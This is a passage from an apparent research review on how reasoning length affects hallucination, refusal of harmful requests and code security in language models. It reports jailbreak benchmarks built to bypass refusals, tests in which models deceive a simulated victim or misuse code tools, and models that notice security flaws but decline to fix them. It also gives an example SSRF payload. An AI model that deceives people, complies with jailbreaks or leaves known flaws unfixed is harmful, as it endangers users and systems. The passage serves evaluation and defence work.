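By the end, the trace describes the model as "fairly sure". The trace repeats the instruction to answer only when sure several times, so the model had not lost track of it. Each "double-check" produced another statement from the same memory, which the model then used as further evidence.

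Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the human tendency to look for support for existing beliefs. They note that *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reported that longer reasoning can reinforce problematic patterns in other tasks. The label describes the text well, but one trace cannot show that the invented details caused the answer. The model may have favoured 2005 for some other reason and produced the details afterwards.

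To look for the pattern across many traces, the researchers measured where the wrong final answer first appeared. On SimpleQA, it appeared 45.7% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's traces at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, the position moved from 68.2% to 26.3%. They conclude that wrong answers appear earlier with longer reasoning, but these positions are relative to the length of the trace. If the traces were eight times as long at high effort, the wrong answer on SimpleQA would first appear about three times as many tokens from the start. The figures show that the model spent a larger share of its trace on an answer it had already mentioned, which is consistent with confirmation bias, but not that it settled on that answer sooner.

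### Switching reasoning on

The comparisons so far are between shorter and longer reasoning. Zhao and colleagues also tested each of six models with reasoning off and with a modest amount of it, averaging about 190 to 620 tokens. For the two GPT-5 models, "off" means the "minimal" setting, which used no reasoning tokens on average. The table gives the six models' results on SimpleQA, and the share of declined questions is calculated from the other two columns.

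| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 39.5% → 27.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 47.4% → 63.5% |

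With reasoning, GPT-5 answered more questions, got twice as many right and made fewer mistakes. The Qwen3 models gave few correct answers in either mode, and reasoning mainly led them to decline more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 gave more correct answers with reasoning but also many more wrong ones. Their error rates on the questions they attempted hardly changed (from 70% to 68% for Gemini and from 62% to 64% for Claude). The Claude comparison isolates the effect of reasoning less well than the others, because only the thinking-mode prompt included an instruction to use the whole token budget.

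Across this table and the earlier results, GPT-5's hallucination rate on SimpleQA fell from 24.5% at minimal reasoning effort to 14.9% at low effort, then rose to about 24% at high effort. High effort produced more than twice as many correct answers as minimal effort, with about the same hallucination rate. Low effort was the best of the three for a user who wants to avoid false claims.

Reasoning helped more on FRAMES, where GPT-5's accuracy rose from 14.6% to 64.9%. Its hallucination rate also rose, from 10.4% to 15.4%, because at minimal effort the model had declined to answer 75% of the questions.

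#### Why reasoning helps with simple recall

The Pink Floyd question has two steps, so it is easy to see why reasoning would help with it, but it is less clear why reasoning would help a model recall a single date. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking to Recall*, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, all of which can answer with reasoning on or off. They asked 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which fills simple templates with names. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* answers was correct.

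Reasoning raised this chance for every model on both sets of questions, and nearly doubled it in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA. It did not help more on questions labeled in the benchmark as needing reasoning or several steps, although there were too few of these for a precise comparison.

The researchers then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's trace with the words "Let me think." repeated until the text was as long as the original trace. With this filler, the model's accuracy on single attempts was 26.2% on SimpleQA and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, compared with 20.6% and 45.7% with reasoning off. Using the phrase only once helped less, so part of the gain came from the extra computation the model does when it processes more tokens. On SimpleQA, the benefit grew as the filler lengthened to 2,048 tokens but shrank at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens.

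Filler never matched real reasoning, so the content of the trace must matter too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the related facts from the model's traces, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning turned off. This short list recovered most of the benefit of the full trace. Recalling facts about a person's career, for example, may make it easier to recall the year of a prize.

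The same mechanism can do harm when the recalled facts are false. Reasoning traces that contained an invented fact ended in a wrong answer more often. However, difficult questions could cause both the invented facts and the wrong answers, so this association does not show that one caused the other.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, estimated how much knowledge models can recover by reasoning. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and distinguished wrong answers about facts the model never stored from wrong answers about facts it stored but failed to recall. For example, a model has stored the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club if it can complete the original Wikipedia passage with the right name. To count as knowing the fact, the model must also answer four questions without the passage, two about each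 part of the fact. More than half of its gradable answers to each question must be correct.

Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33%. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. The gains were largest for obscure facts and for questions that reversed the order of the original text.

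These gains do not conflict with the information bound described earlier, because the facts were already in the models. They also fit the results of Zhao and colleagues, whose models gained most of their accuracy from the first few hundred tokens of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues compared no reasoning with the default setting and did not test whether higher settings recover more.

Neither study of recall measured how often reasoning makes a model answer when it should decline. Gekhman and colleagues gave credit if any of several attempts was right, so guessing more often could only help a model's score. Calderon and colleagues excluded declined answers from grading, but these were rare, so the facts recovered through reasoning must mostly have replaced wrong answers. Reasoning therefore probably reduced false claims in their test, which is one of the more recent because it included GPT-5.2.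 Wikipedia facts make this result more likely because models are likely to have stored them. SimpleQA asks for more obscure facts, so reasoning has less stored knowledge to recover.

Prompts can also encourage a model to reason better about facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding "think step-by-step" to closed-book questions improved the results of four reasoning models, though gpt-oss-20b gained only 1.1% on one benchmark and 1.3% on another. The prompt did not help with mathematics, perhaps because training had already taught the models to reason well about it.

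### The same model with and without search

If missing information limits longer reasoning, longer reasoning should work better when the model can look things up. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard research questions. One question asks for the title of an animated film from the 1980s, given a description of an article about the film and the fact that someone with the same name as the article's author won a certain architecture medal.

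When the model had a search tool, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its hallucination rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. The share of questions it declined barely changed (from about 42% to 39%), so the improvement did not come from greater caution. Among the questions it attempted, its error rate fell from 29% to 13%.

Without search, accuracy stayed the same even though the model used almost 20 times as many reasoning tokens. Its hallucination rate rose by more than ten points.

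This is some of the clearest evidence that the effect of reasoning depends on the available information, since both tests used the same model and questions. The tests can't separate the effect of better reasoning from that of more searching, because a model may run more searches at high effort. Either way, high effort is a reasonable setting for a difficult question if the model can search, but it is risky if the model can't.

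The results also limit what we can infer from closed-book tests about ordinary use, because many applications let the model search. A rise of 25 points on SimpleQA applies only to a model working from memory.

### Does the training recipe decide the direction?

The experiments above keep the model fixed. The separate debate over whether training a model to reason makes it hallucinate more relies mostly on comparisons between different models.

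Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* that whether reasoning models hallucinate more depends on how they were trained. They compared 12 reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, an easier set of general-knowledge questions. They grouped the reasoning models by whether developers had trained them on worked examples of reasoning, with reinforcement learning, or with both in sequence. The table shows the accuracy of six pairs, with the non-reasoning version first.

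| Recipe | Models compared | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Both | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
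| Examples only | Llama 3.1 8B and its R1-Distill version | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Examples only | Llama 3.3 70B and its R1-Distill version | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

All four models trained with the full recipe improved on both benchmarks. All three trained only with reinforcement learning got worse on TriviaQA, and all five trained only on examples had lower average accuracy.

The pattern is regular, but it concerns accuracy, and Yao and colleagues treat a loss of accuracy as a rise in hallucination. A model can also lose accuracy by declining more questions or by failing to finish. The researchers describe traces that repeated the same thought until the model ran out of space and gave no answer, which is a failure but not a false claim. This sort of repetition appeared in 17.8% of the wrong SimpleQA outputs from DeepMath-Zero, a model trained only with reinforcement learning,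 compared with 5.6% for a model with the full recipe.

A model's accuracy can fall even as it makes fewer false claims. Yao and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B's accuracy on SimpleQA was 5.2%, below its base model's 7.8%, and counted it among the models that hallucinate more. When Zhao and colleagues switched on reasoning in Qwen3-14B, accuracy also fell slightly, but the rate of wrong answers fell by more than 15 points because the model declined to answer more often. The second result doesn't refute the first, because Yao and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B with its base model, while Zhao and colleagues compared it with itself with reasoning off.

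These models also differ in many ways besides the recipe. Companies tend to use the full recipe for their flagship models, which probably receive better data and more varied training. Some of the non-reasoning models were base models, which had learned only to predict text, while others had already learned to follow instructions. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on released models and that a stricter study would control the training. Only one of the 12 pairs compares the same model with reasoning on and off. That model, Qwen3-32B, was more accurate with reasoning on.

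They also argue from calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. To estimate confidence, they asked a model the same question ten times and measured how often it gave its most common answer. On TriviaQA, the average gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from 0.146 to 0.12 in a model with the full recipe. It widened in the models with a partial recipe, for example by 0.073 in Qwen3-14B. Poor calibration could help explain hallucination because it makes it harder for a model to decide when to abstain.

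Their other test of uncertainty is less convincing. They trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be correct. Nine of the ten accuracy figures in their table for this classifier are identical to the models' own accuracy on TriviaQA. This looks like a copying error, so the table is not separate evidence.

Other researchers dispute the claim about the full recipe. Hu and colleagues cite Li and Ng (2025), who found that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even when training on examples comes first. Hu and colleagues also see growing evidence that reasoning models in general hallucinate more. A small model trained only to solve mathematics problems may have become worse at recalling facts, and its developer may not have checked for this.

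### Long answers

Short questions reveal little about how a model writes a biography or explains a historical event, because a long answer of this kind may contain dozens of claims. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) compared two reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of prompts that call for long answers. They measured factual precision with VeriScore, an automated tool that splits each answer into claims and searches the web for evidence.

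| Model | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 |

Both reasoning models had lower precision on all six sets. Alibaba's QwQ-32B gave more supported claims, but it must have added even more unsupported ones. DeepSeek-R1 gave fewer supported claims than DeepSeek-V3.

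DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 on the short questions used by Yao and colleagues but lost to it on long answers. Short questions test whether a model can find one fact, while long answers also test whether it leaves out details it doesn't know. Reasoning could help with the first without helping with the second. As with the code experiments, R1 and V3 differ in more than their reasoning.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o judge which of two answers was more helpful. It preferred QwQ-32B's answer to its counterpart's 68.0% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 55.0% of the time, despite their lower precision. A model's preferences don't show what people would prefer, but the result suggests that a less accurate answer can look better, so readers might not notice the lower accuracy.

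#### Training a model to reason about facts

Chen and colleagues suspected that the loss of precision came from training on mathematics and code, which gives no reward for accurate facts. They therefore trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small non-reasoning model from Meta, to write a reasoning trace before long factual answers. The model first learned from examples and then went through reinforcement learning with this reward:

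reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × J

Here T is the number of claims in the answer, F is the number that the evidence supports, and J is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's answer and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count. An answer with a single supported claim scores 0.50 on the first term, so the model cannot get the highest score by giving one safe fact. Five supported claims out of five score 0.83, and 30 out of 40 score 0.73. With μ = 0.1, the judge's preference for the 40-claim answer would almost make up the difference.

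The researchers tried several versions of the reward. The table gives averages across the six sets of prompts, and the last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer over the original one.

| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
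| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

Rewarding precision and detail produced the most accurate answers but also the least helpful, because the model learned to pad them with true but irrelevant statements. When asked who Leon Wildes was in an early experiment, a model identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. Adding relevance to the reward largely solved this. The researchers' main model, which was rewarded for precision and relevance, makes about half as many unsupported claims as the original model and more supported ones.

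A small model can therefore reason at length and still become more factually precise. Its reasoning traces grew longer early in this training. But every trained version wrote a trace, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from reasoning. The same reward might have improved a model that answers directly. No person checked the claims, although the researchers reduced the risk of overfitting to their evaluator by using different models to evaluate answers during training and in the final test.

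### A stricter test of the trade-off

People often describe these results as a trade-off in which better reasoning costs factual accuracy. Yu and colleagues set out what it would take to show this. A single change, such as a higher effort setting, would have to improve a model's reasoning ability and reduce its factual reliability, with everything else held constant:

ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F

ΔR is the change in a measure of reasoning, ΔF is the change in a measure of factual reliability, and the two δ values, chosen in advance, are the smallest changes the researchers consider meaningful. None of the 58 sources they reviewed met this standard.

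The comparisons by Yao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues do not isolate the effect of reasoning because the models differ in several ways at once. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues mostly hold the model and the questions constant, but they measure reasoning in tokens, and a longer trace does not necessarily contain better reasoning. They also show that much of the effect comes from a change in how often the models attempt an answer.

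Meeting this standard takes more than showing that longer reasoning produces more false claims. A user who gets a wrong date at high effort, but would have gotten "I don't know" at low effort, is worse off whether or not the model also became better at mathematics. The results for GPT-5, o3-mini and gpt-oss-20b are good evidence of this harm on closed-book questions. An experiment could test for the trade-off itself by running the same models on mathematics problems and SimpleQA at each effort level, with the size of a meaningful change on each fixed beforehand.

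## Safety tests that use harmful requests

The experiments so far used ordinary programming tasks and questions. Much of the safety literature on reasoning models instead measures how often models comply with harmful requests, such as a request for malware or a fabricated news story. These tests can show whether a model will produce malicious code or false claims when asked, but not how often it writes insecure code or makes false claims by mistake.

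### Why researchers test for refusal

Safety tests use harmful requests partly because developers train models to refuse them. According to *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025), the most common method of safety training teaches a model to respond to harmful instructions with a direct refusal, such as "I'm sorry". Researchers count refusals to check whether this training works.

Refusals are also easier to grade than facts or code. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) uses requests so plainly harmful that the correct response is always to refuse, so the grader needs no reference answer or security test. Ready-made sets of such requests make it easy to compare many models. For example, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 models by their average compliance rate across five sets.

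If someone asks for a program that steals passwords, a program that doesn't run does less harm than one that does. A model that becomes better at programming can therefore score worse on safety tests that use harmful requests, even if it is no more willing to comply.

### SafeChain's models, prompts and grader

In their abstract, Jiang and colleagues name insecure code and misinformation as possible harms of long reasoning. They tested 13 reasoning models, seven of which were DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller R1-Distill versions. They used 310 StrongReject requests that violate developers' policies and 250 WildJailbreak prompts that disguise harmful requests to get past a model's refusals.

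To choose an automated grader, the researchers labelled 360 responses by hand and dropped 88 that they could not confidently call safe or unsafe. Llama-Guard, a model from Meta that classifies text as safe or unsafe, matched 88.2% of the remaining labels, while a search for stock refusal phrases matched only 70.2%. Llama-Guard would probably do worse on the 88 ambiguous responses. Because its error rate is about 12%, a difference of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is safer.

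The share of safe responses on StrongReject ranged from 19.2% for the smallest R1-Distill model to 97.1% for QwQ. On WildJailbreak, QwQ's share was only 64.0%. Jiang and colleagues added Claude 3.7 Sonnet after the preprint and gave it a smaller test, with five responses per prompt. All its StrongReject responses were safe, as were 99.2% of those on WildJailbreak. The final paper still includes the preprint's statement that no model did well on both sets. Claude's result suggests that a reasoning model can refuse almost every harmful request, though filters outside the model may have improved that result.

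They also compared the largest R1-Distill model with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which DeepSeek had trained further to create it. GPT-4o rated Llama's response safer in 45.7% of 350 pairs and the R1-Distill model's safer in 32.3%. Yong and Bach found that training on harmless reasoning tasks, such as mathematics problems, can weaken a model's refusals. Both results concern the effect of training, not of longer reasoning in the same model.

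### Why unsafe responses are longer

Jiang and colleagues found that unsafe responses tended to be longer than safe ones. This is only a correlation, and a simple explanation is that complying with a harmful request takes more words than refusing it. Refusing to write ten fake restaurant reviews takes a sentence or two, while writing them takes several hundred words. Unsafe responses would therefore be longer even if the amount of reasoning had no effect on whether the model complied. A longer response also gives the grader more text in which to find something unsafe.

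*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 reasoning models and found a correlation in the opposite direction. Models with longer responses and longer sentences tended to give less risky answers (a rank correlation of about −0.53). Both correlations can hold because one is across responses and the other is across models.

### Unsafe traces and safe answers

Jiang and colleagues graded the reasoning trace and the final answer together in their main results. They also graded the two parts separately for DeepSeek-R1 and the R1-Distill models:

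| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| StrongReject, safe trace | 41.1% | 1.7% |
| StrongReject, unsafe trace | 22.4% | 34.8% |
| WildJailbreak, safe trace | 49.0% | 6.5% |
| WildJailbreak, unsafe trace | 8.1% | 36.5% |

On StrongReject, 96% of safe traces ended in a safe answer, compared with 39% of unsafe traces. On WildJailbreak, the figures were 88% and 18%. This doesn't prove that unsafe traces cause unsafe answers, because the model's failure to recognize a request as harmful could cause both.

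The table also shows that users get unsafe content more often when they can see the trace as well as the answer. On StrongReject, 36.5% of the answers were unsafe, but 58.9% of the responses had something unsafe in the trace, the answer or both. Jiang and colleagues attribute the safe answers that follow unsafe traces to the models' ability to reflect and correct themselves.

### Removing, shortening and extending the trace

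Jiang and colleagues then changed the length of the trace in the six R1-Distill models. They compared the default with three settings:

- ZeroThink gives the model an empty trace, so it has to answer immediately.
- LessThink supplies a trace of one sentence, which says that the model can answer without much thought.
- MoreThink extends the trace by inserting "Wait", as Zhao and colleagues did, up to ten times or until the trace reaches 10,000 tokens.

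The table gives the share of safe responses on StrongReject, with the share on WildJailbreak in brackets. The settings are ordered from the shortest trace to the longest.

| R1-Distill model | ZeroThink | LessThink | Default | MoreThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 95.2% (92.8%) | 71.2% (68.4%) | 19.2% (48.8%) | 31.0% (61.2%) |
| 7B | 99.7% (89.2%) | 94.2% (64.0%) | 36.4% (49.6%) | 42.2% (52.0%) |
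| 8B | 99.7% (96.8%) | 98.1% (70.8%) | 46.6% (48.8%) | 61.3% (52.0%) |
| 14B | 99.7% (97.6%) | 99.4% (81.2%) | 42.8% (54.8%) | 73.2% (57.6%) |
| 32B | 99.7% (98.8%) | 99.7% (92.4%) | 50.5% (57.2%) | 76.4% (58.8%) |
| 70B | 99.7% (98.8%) | 99.7% (94.8%) | 55.3% (67.2%) | 86.9% (73.6%) |

Every model was safest, or tied for safest, with no reasoning. But every model was also safer with forced extra reasoning (MoreThink) than at its default length, so harm did not rise steadily with the length of the trace. On StrongReject, MoreThink's safety gains were large for most models, reaching up to 32 percentage points. On WildJailbreak, four of the six gains were between 1.6 and 3.2 points, which could be due to chance. However, a second run with five responses per prompt also found a gain for every model.

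Part of ZeroThink's advantage comes from the grading. A response with a safe answer counts as unsafe if its trace is unsafe, and an empty trace can't be. Grading can't explain the whole effect, because at the default length more than a third of the StrongReject answers were unsafe even when judged without their traces, compared with less than 5% of the responses from any model under ZeroThink. One possible reason for the remaining difference is that safety training teaches models to refuse in the first words of a response, and without a trace, the response starts with the answer.

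ZeroThink may also make models refuse harmless requests. Jiang and colleagues did not report testing this for the three settings, and a model that refused everything would score 100%.

The researchers suggest that MoreThink works because the longer trace gives the model a chance to reflect. In their example, an 8B model was asked how to make a weapon and began by considering relevant materials. After being made to continue, it described this as a mistake and eventually refused. However, the word "Wait" may itself encourage a model to reconsider, so the experiment does not separate the word's effect from that of length. The researchers tested Llama-Guard on responses of ordinary length, and it may be less reliable on traces of 10,000 tokens.

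These results are a poor guide to ordinary programming. A developer who switched off reasoning because of this table might get slightly less secure code, judging by the experiments of Rawal and colleagues.

### Training on safe reasoning traces

ZeroThink gives up the benefits of reasoning and MoreThink takes a lot of compute, so Jiang and colleagues also tried training. They took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, about half of them harmless, and had the 70B R1-Distill model answer each one five times. They kept a prompt only if Llama-Guard rated all five responses safe, then picked one of the five at random. The resulting dataset, SafeChain, has 40,000 prompts with responses that include a reasoning trace. For comparison, they paired the same prompts with safe GPT-3.5 responses, which have no long trace.

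The results for the 7B model were:

| | Before training | GPT-3.5 responses | SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe on StrongReject | 36.4% | 95.2% | 53.4% |
| Safe on WildJailbreak | 49.6% | 96.8% | 61.2% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 3.2% | 8.4% | 4.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.3% | 14.5% | 39.6% |
| HumanEval | 39.0% | 62.2% | 63.4% |

The GPT-3.5 responses made the model much safer but more than halved its score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that tests programming but not security. SafeChain preserved that score but improved safety much less. Yet both datasets raised the model's score by more than 20 points on HumanEval, which also tests programming but not security.

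### Qwen3 with thinking on and off

Gao and colleagues tested Qwen3 models on 1,128 harmful requests, with thinking on and off. GPT-4o rated how risky each answer was and how easily someone could act on it.

The effect of thinking depended on model size. Thinking made the answers riskier in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and in the largest, with 235 billion. In mid-sized models, it led to more refusals, less risky answers and less usable instructions.

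Gao and colleagues attribute the last result to an "always-help" tendency, in which the model treats a harmful request as if it had a legitimate purpose. With thinking on, 79.6% of the largest model's answers contained no explicit refusal, compared with 29.5% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. But they tested only one Qwen3 model of the largest size, so something other than its size, such as its training, could explain the reversal.

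The mid-sized Qwen3 models also behaved differently from the R1-Distill models, which were safer without reasoning at every size. Qwen3 has a built-in option to answer without thinking, whereas Jiang and colleagues had to force an empty trace on the R1-Distill models. Gao and colleagues rated the answer separately from the trace, so removing the trace could not by itself improve the answer's rating.

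### Requests for malicious code and deception

Most harmful requests in these tests do not involve code or false claims, but three tests in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) do. One consists of requests that a model misuse its ability to run code, for example by breaking out of its restricted environment. Another consists of requests for help with cyberattacks. In the third, the model has to deceive another model, which plays a victim, into revealing sensitive information or running malware. The table gives the share of safe responses or, for the deception test, the share of conversations in which the model did not try to deceive.

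| | Code misuse | Cyberattacks | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.4% | 27.1% | 4.0% |
| R1-Distill 70B (reasoning) | 43.2% | 22.3% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.2% | 14.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 49.6% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 95.4% | 80.9% | 95.0% |

Both DeepSeek reasoning models did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts on the two tests that involve code or cyberattacks. But o3-mini, also a reasoning model, was by far the safest of the five. Zhou and colleagues suspect that R1 had too little safety training. In these two tests, they counted a response as safe if it contained nothing useful to an attacker, so some of the difference may come from the models' ability to help an attacker rather than their willingness to do so.

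The code-misuse results also do not predict how secure a model's ordinary code is. R1 was much less safe than V3 on that test, but Rawal and colleagues found that, on single requests, almost the same share of each model's working code was insecure.

When told to deceive, R1 was also more persuasive than V3, averaging 3.78 out of 5 to V3's 2.58. Llama 3.3 assigned the scores, and no human victims took part. The result suggests that a reasoning model could be better at deceiving people on request, but it does not measure how often the model misleads a user who wants the truth.

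SafeChain's results include a category for disinformation and deception. The figures for each category appear to be the share of unsafe responses, although Jiang and colleagues describe them as safety scores. For instance, the smallest R1-Distill model's six category figures average 80%, which matches its overall safe share of 19.2% only if they count unsafe responses. If so, 64% of that model's responses in the disinformation category were unsafe, compared with 26% for the 70B version and 6% for DeepSeek-R1 itself.

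DeepSeek-R1 rarely wrote disinformation on request in this test, but it can still give a false answer to a harmless question, such as the one about Kalai's dissertation.

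## Studies of the reasoning text and attempts to correct it

When a model shows its reasoning trace, researchers can look for the point where a flaw or false claim first appears, which the final output alone doesn't reveal. They can also change the text at that point and see whether the output changes. Models often write flawed code well before the end of the trace and seldom fix it unaided, but they usually fix it when a warning points to the flaw. False claims have been harder to correct than flawed code.

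### Flawed drafts in the trace

Han and colleagues gave six open models 173 programming tasks from CWEval and SecCodeBench. All six delivered some insecure programs, and most of the delivered lines had already appeared in a draft in the reasoning trace. The draft that best matched the delivered program ended 45% to 89% of the way through the trace, depending on the model and benchmark. After that draft, the models wrote another 203 to 6,028 tokens on average, in which they could have found and fixed a flaw.

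The models sometimes repaired vulnerable code while reasoning. The researchers ran a scanner over the reasoning traces and, for runs that ended in secure code, checked its alarms by hand. In 45 cases, the model had written a vulnerable draft and later repaired it without help. The scanner also raised alarms in the traces of 299 runs that ended in insecure code, so the models repaired roughly one flawed draft in eight.

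DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 25 of these 45 repairs and delivered 51 insecure programs. The other five models together made 20 repairs and delivered 273 insecure programs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote an average of more than 5,000 tokens after its draft, and no other model averaged as many as 2,000. This fits the argument that longer reasoning gives a model room to review its work. However, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote the second-most tokens after its draft but made only 5 repairs and delivered 67 insecure programs. The six models also differ in many ways besides the length of their traces.

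Han and colleagues also searched the traces for words beginning with "secur" or "vulnerab". Among runs whose traces contained such a word, between 5.4% and 61.1% of the working programs were still insecure, but the code was usually safer than when the trace didn't mention security. For GLM-5.3-Flash on CWEval, the published percentages correspond to 2 insecure programs out of 37 when the trace mentioned security and 10 out of 54 when it did not. This association doesn't show that mentioning security made the code safer, because some tasks may both lead a model to mention security and be easier to make secure.

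#### A danger named and then forgotten

In one trace, the model mentions a danger but still writes code with that flaw. The task was to write a function that builds a web address from a trusted domain and a user-supplied prefix. For example, the domain `example.com` and the prefix `shop` should give `https://shop.example.com`.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote early in its trace that the characters `#` and `?` make a prefix invalid. It then drafted a function whose check rejected only slashes and empty prefixes. In its review of the draft, it wrote that the check was sufficient, and it delivered the code unchanged.

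An attacker can exploit this by entering `evil.com#` as the prefix, which gives `https://evil.com#.example.com`. The server name in a web address ends at the `#`, so a program that follows this address contacts `evil.com` instead of the trusted domain. The flaw is called server-side request forgery (CWE-918) because it lets an attacker make someone else's server send requests to an address the attacker chooses.

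The model had the necessary knowledge, since it had already written down the two characters. In the terms used earlier, the failure was compute-limited. The extra reasoning did not help because the model reviewed the cases in the draft without returning to the earlier list.

Such failures also occur when the prompt asks for security. Han and colleagues told two of the models that their code would run in production under strict security requirements, and instructed them to reread their drafts and fix any weaknesses. In 187 runs, the code worked but was still insecure. In 72% of these, the model had identified the potential vulnerability in its trace. Sometimes it declined to fix the flaw because the user hadn't asked for a fix or another part of the system was supposedly responsible. In other cases its fix was incomplete. Some fixes, for example, blocked requests to private network addresses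 but still followed redirects, which can lead to the same addresses. In the remaining 28%, the model considered unrelated risks and missed the flaw.

### Interrupting the trace with a warning

Because the flawed code often exists before the model delivers it, a scanner can look for the flaw while the model is still reasoning. Han and colleagues built a system called SecReason that does this in four steps:

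1. A parser reads the trace as the model writes it and recognizes each complete statement inside a block of code.
2. A static analyser checks each new statement for flaws visible in that statement alone, such as the use of a weak hash function. At the end of certain functions and of each code block, it also looks for flaws that span several statements, such as user input that reaches a shell command.
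3. If a rule matches, the system pauses the model and adds a warning to the trace. The warning names the flaw, quotes the code and suggests a fix.
4. The model continues from the warning, with its earlier reasoning still in place.

For a command injection like the one in the ping function, the warning suggests passing the command as a list of arguments without a shell. The system interrupts the model at most three times per rule.

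The researchers tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which they ran on their own server so they could pause them. The table gives the correct-and-secure rate.

| | Qwen3.6, CWEval | Qwen3.6, SecCodeBench | Gemma 4, CWEval | Gemma 4, SecCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 14.4% | 10.8% | 4.5% | 8.6% |
| Security instruction in the prompt | 66.2% | 57.4% | 63.9% | 55.5% |
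| Warning after the final answer | 84.6% | 67.2% | 96.1% | 77.3% |
| Warning inside the trace | 88.2% | 72.8% | 98.1% | 81.4% |

When warnings were placed inside the reasoning trace, at most 3.1% of runs ended in working but insecure code. Warning the model after it had finished was only two to six points less effective, but used 1.5 to 2.4 times as many tokens. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the warning's content rather than its timing.

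Longer output does not explain the benefit either. In three of the four columns, the runs with a security instruction used more tokens than the runs with warnings inside the trace, but their correct-and-secure rate was at least 22 points lower. When Han and colleagues removed only the suggested fix from the warning, the rate over both benchmarks fell from 80.5% to 60.3% for Qwen3.6 and from 88.3% to 62.4% for Gemma 4.

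The researchers first ran each model five times on every task without help and kept only the tasks on which at least one run produced working but insecure code. This left 78 of the 173 tasks for Qwen3.6 and 75 for Gemma 4. The rates in the table are therefore not estimates for ordinary programming. The low rates in the first row are partly due to this selection, which excluded all the tasks that the models already handled securely.

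The scanner's rules also fitted the benchmarks unusually well, catching 99.7% of the insecure programs. A language model had written them after seeing the two models' unaided programs for the same tasks. To test whether such rules generalize, the researchers had new rules written from a random half of the tasks. These caught 97.0% of the insecure programs for that half but only 7.0% for the other half.

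The improvement was much smaller with the Semgrep analyser's standard rules, because most of the insecure programs triggered no warning. The correct-and-secure rate rose from 12.6% to 27.7% for Qwen3.6 and from 6.9% to 23.2% for Gemma 4. These figures are a better guide to what a developer could expect from an ordinary scanner, although they still come from the selected tasks.

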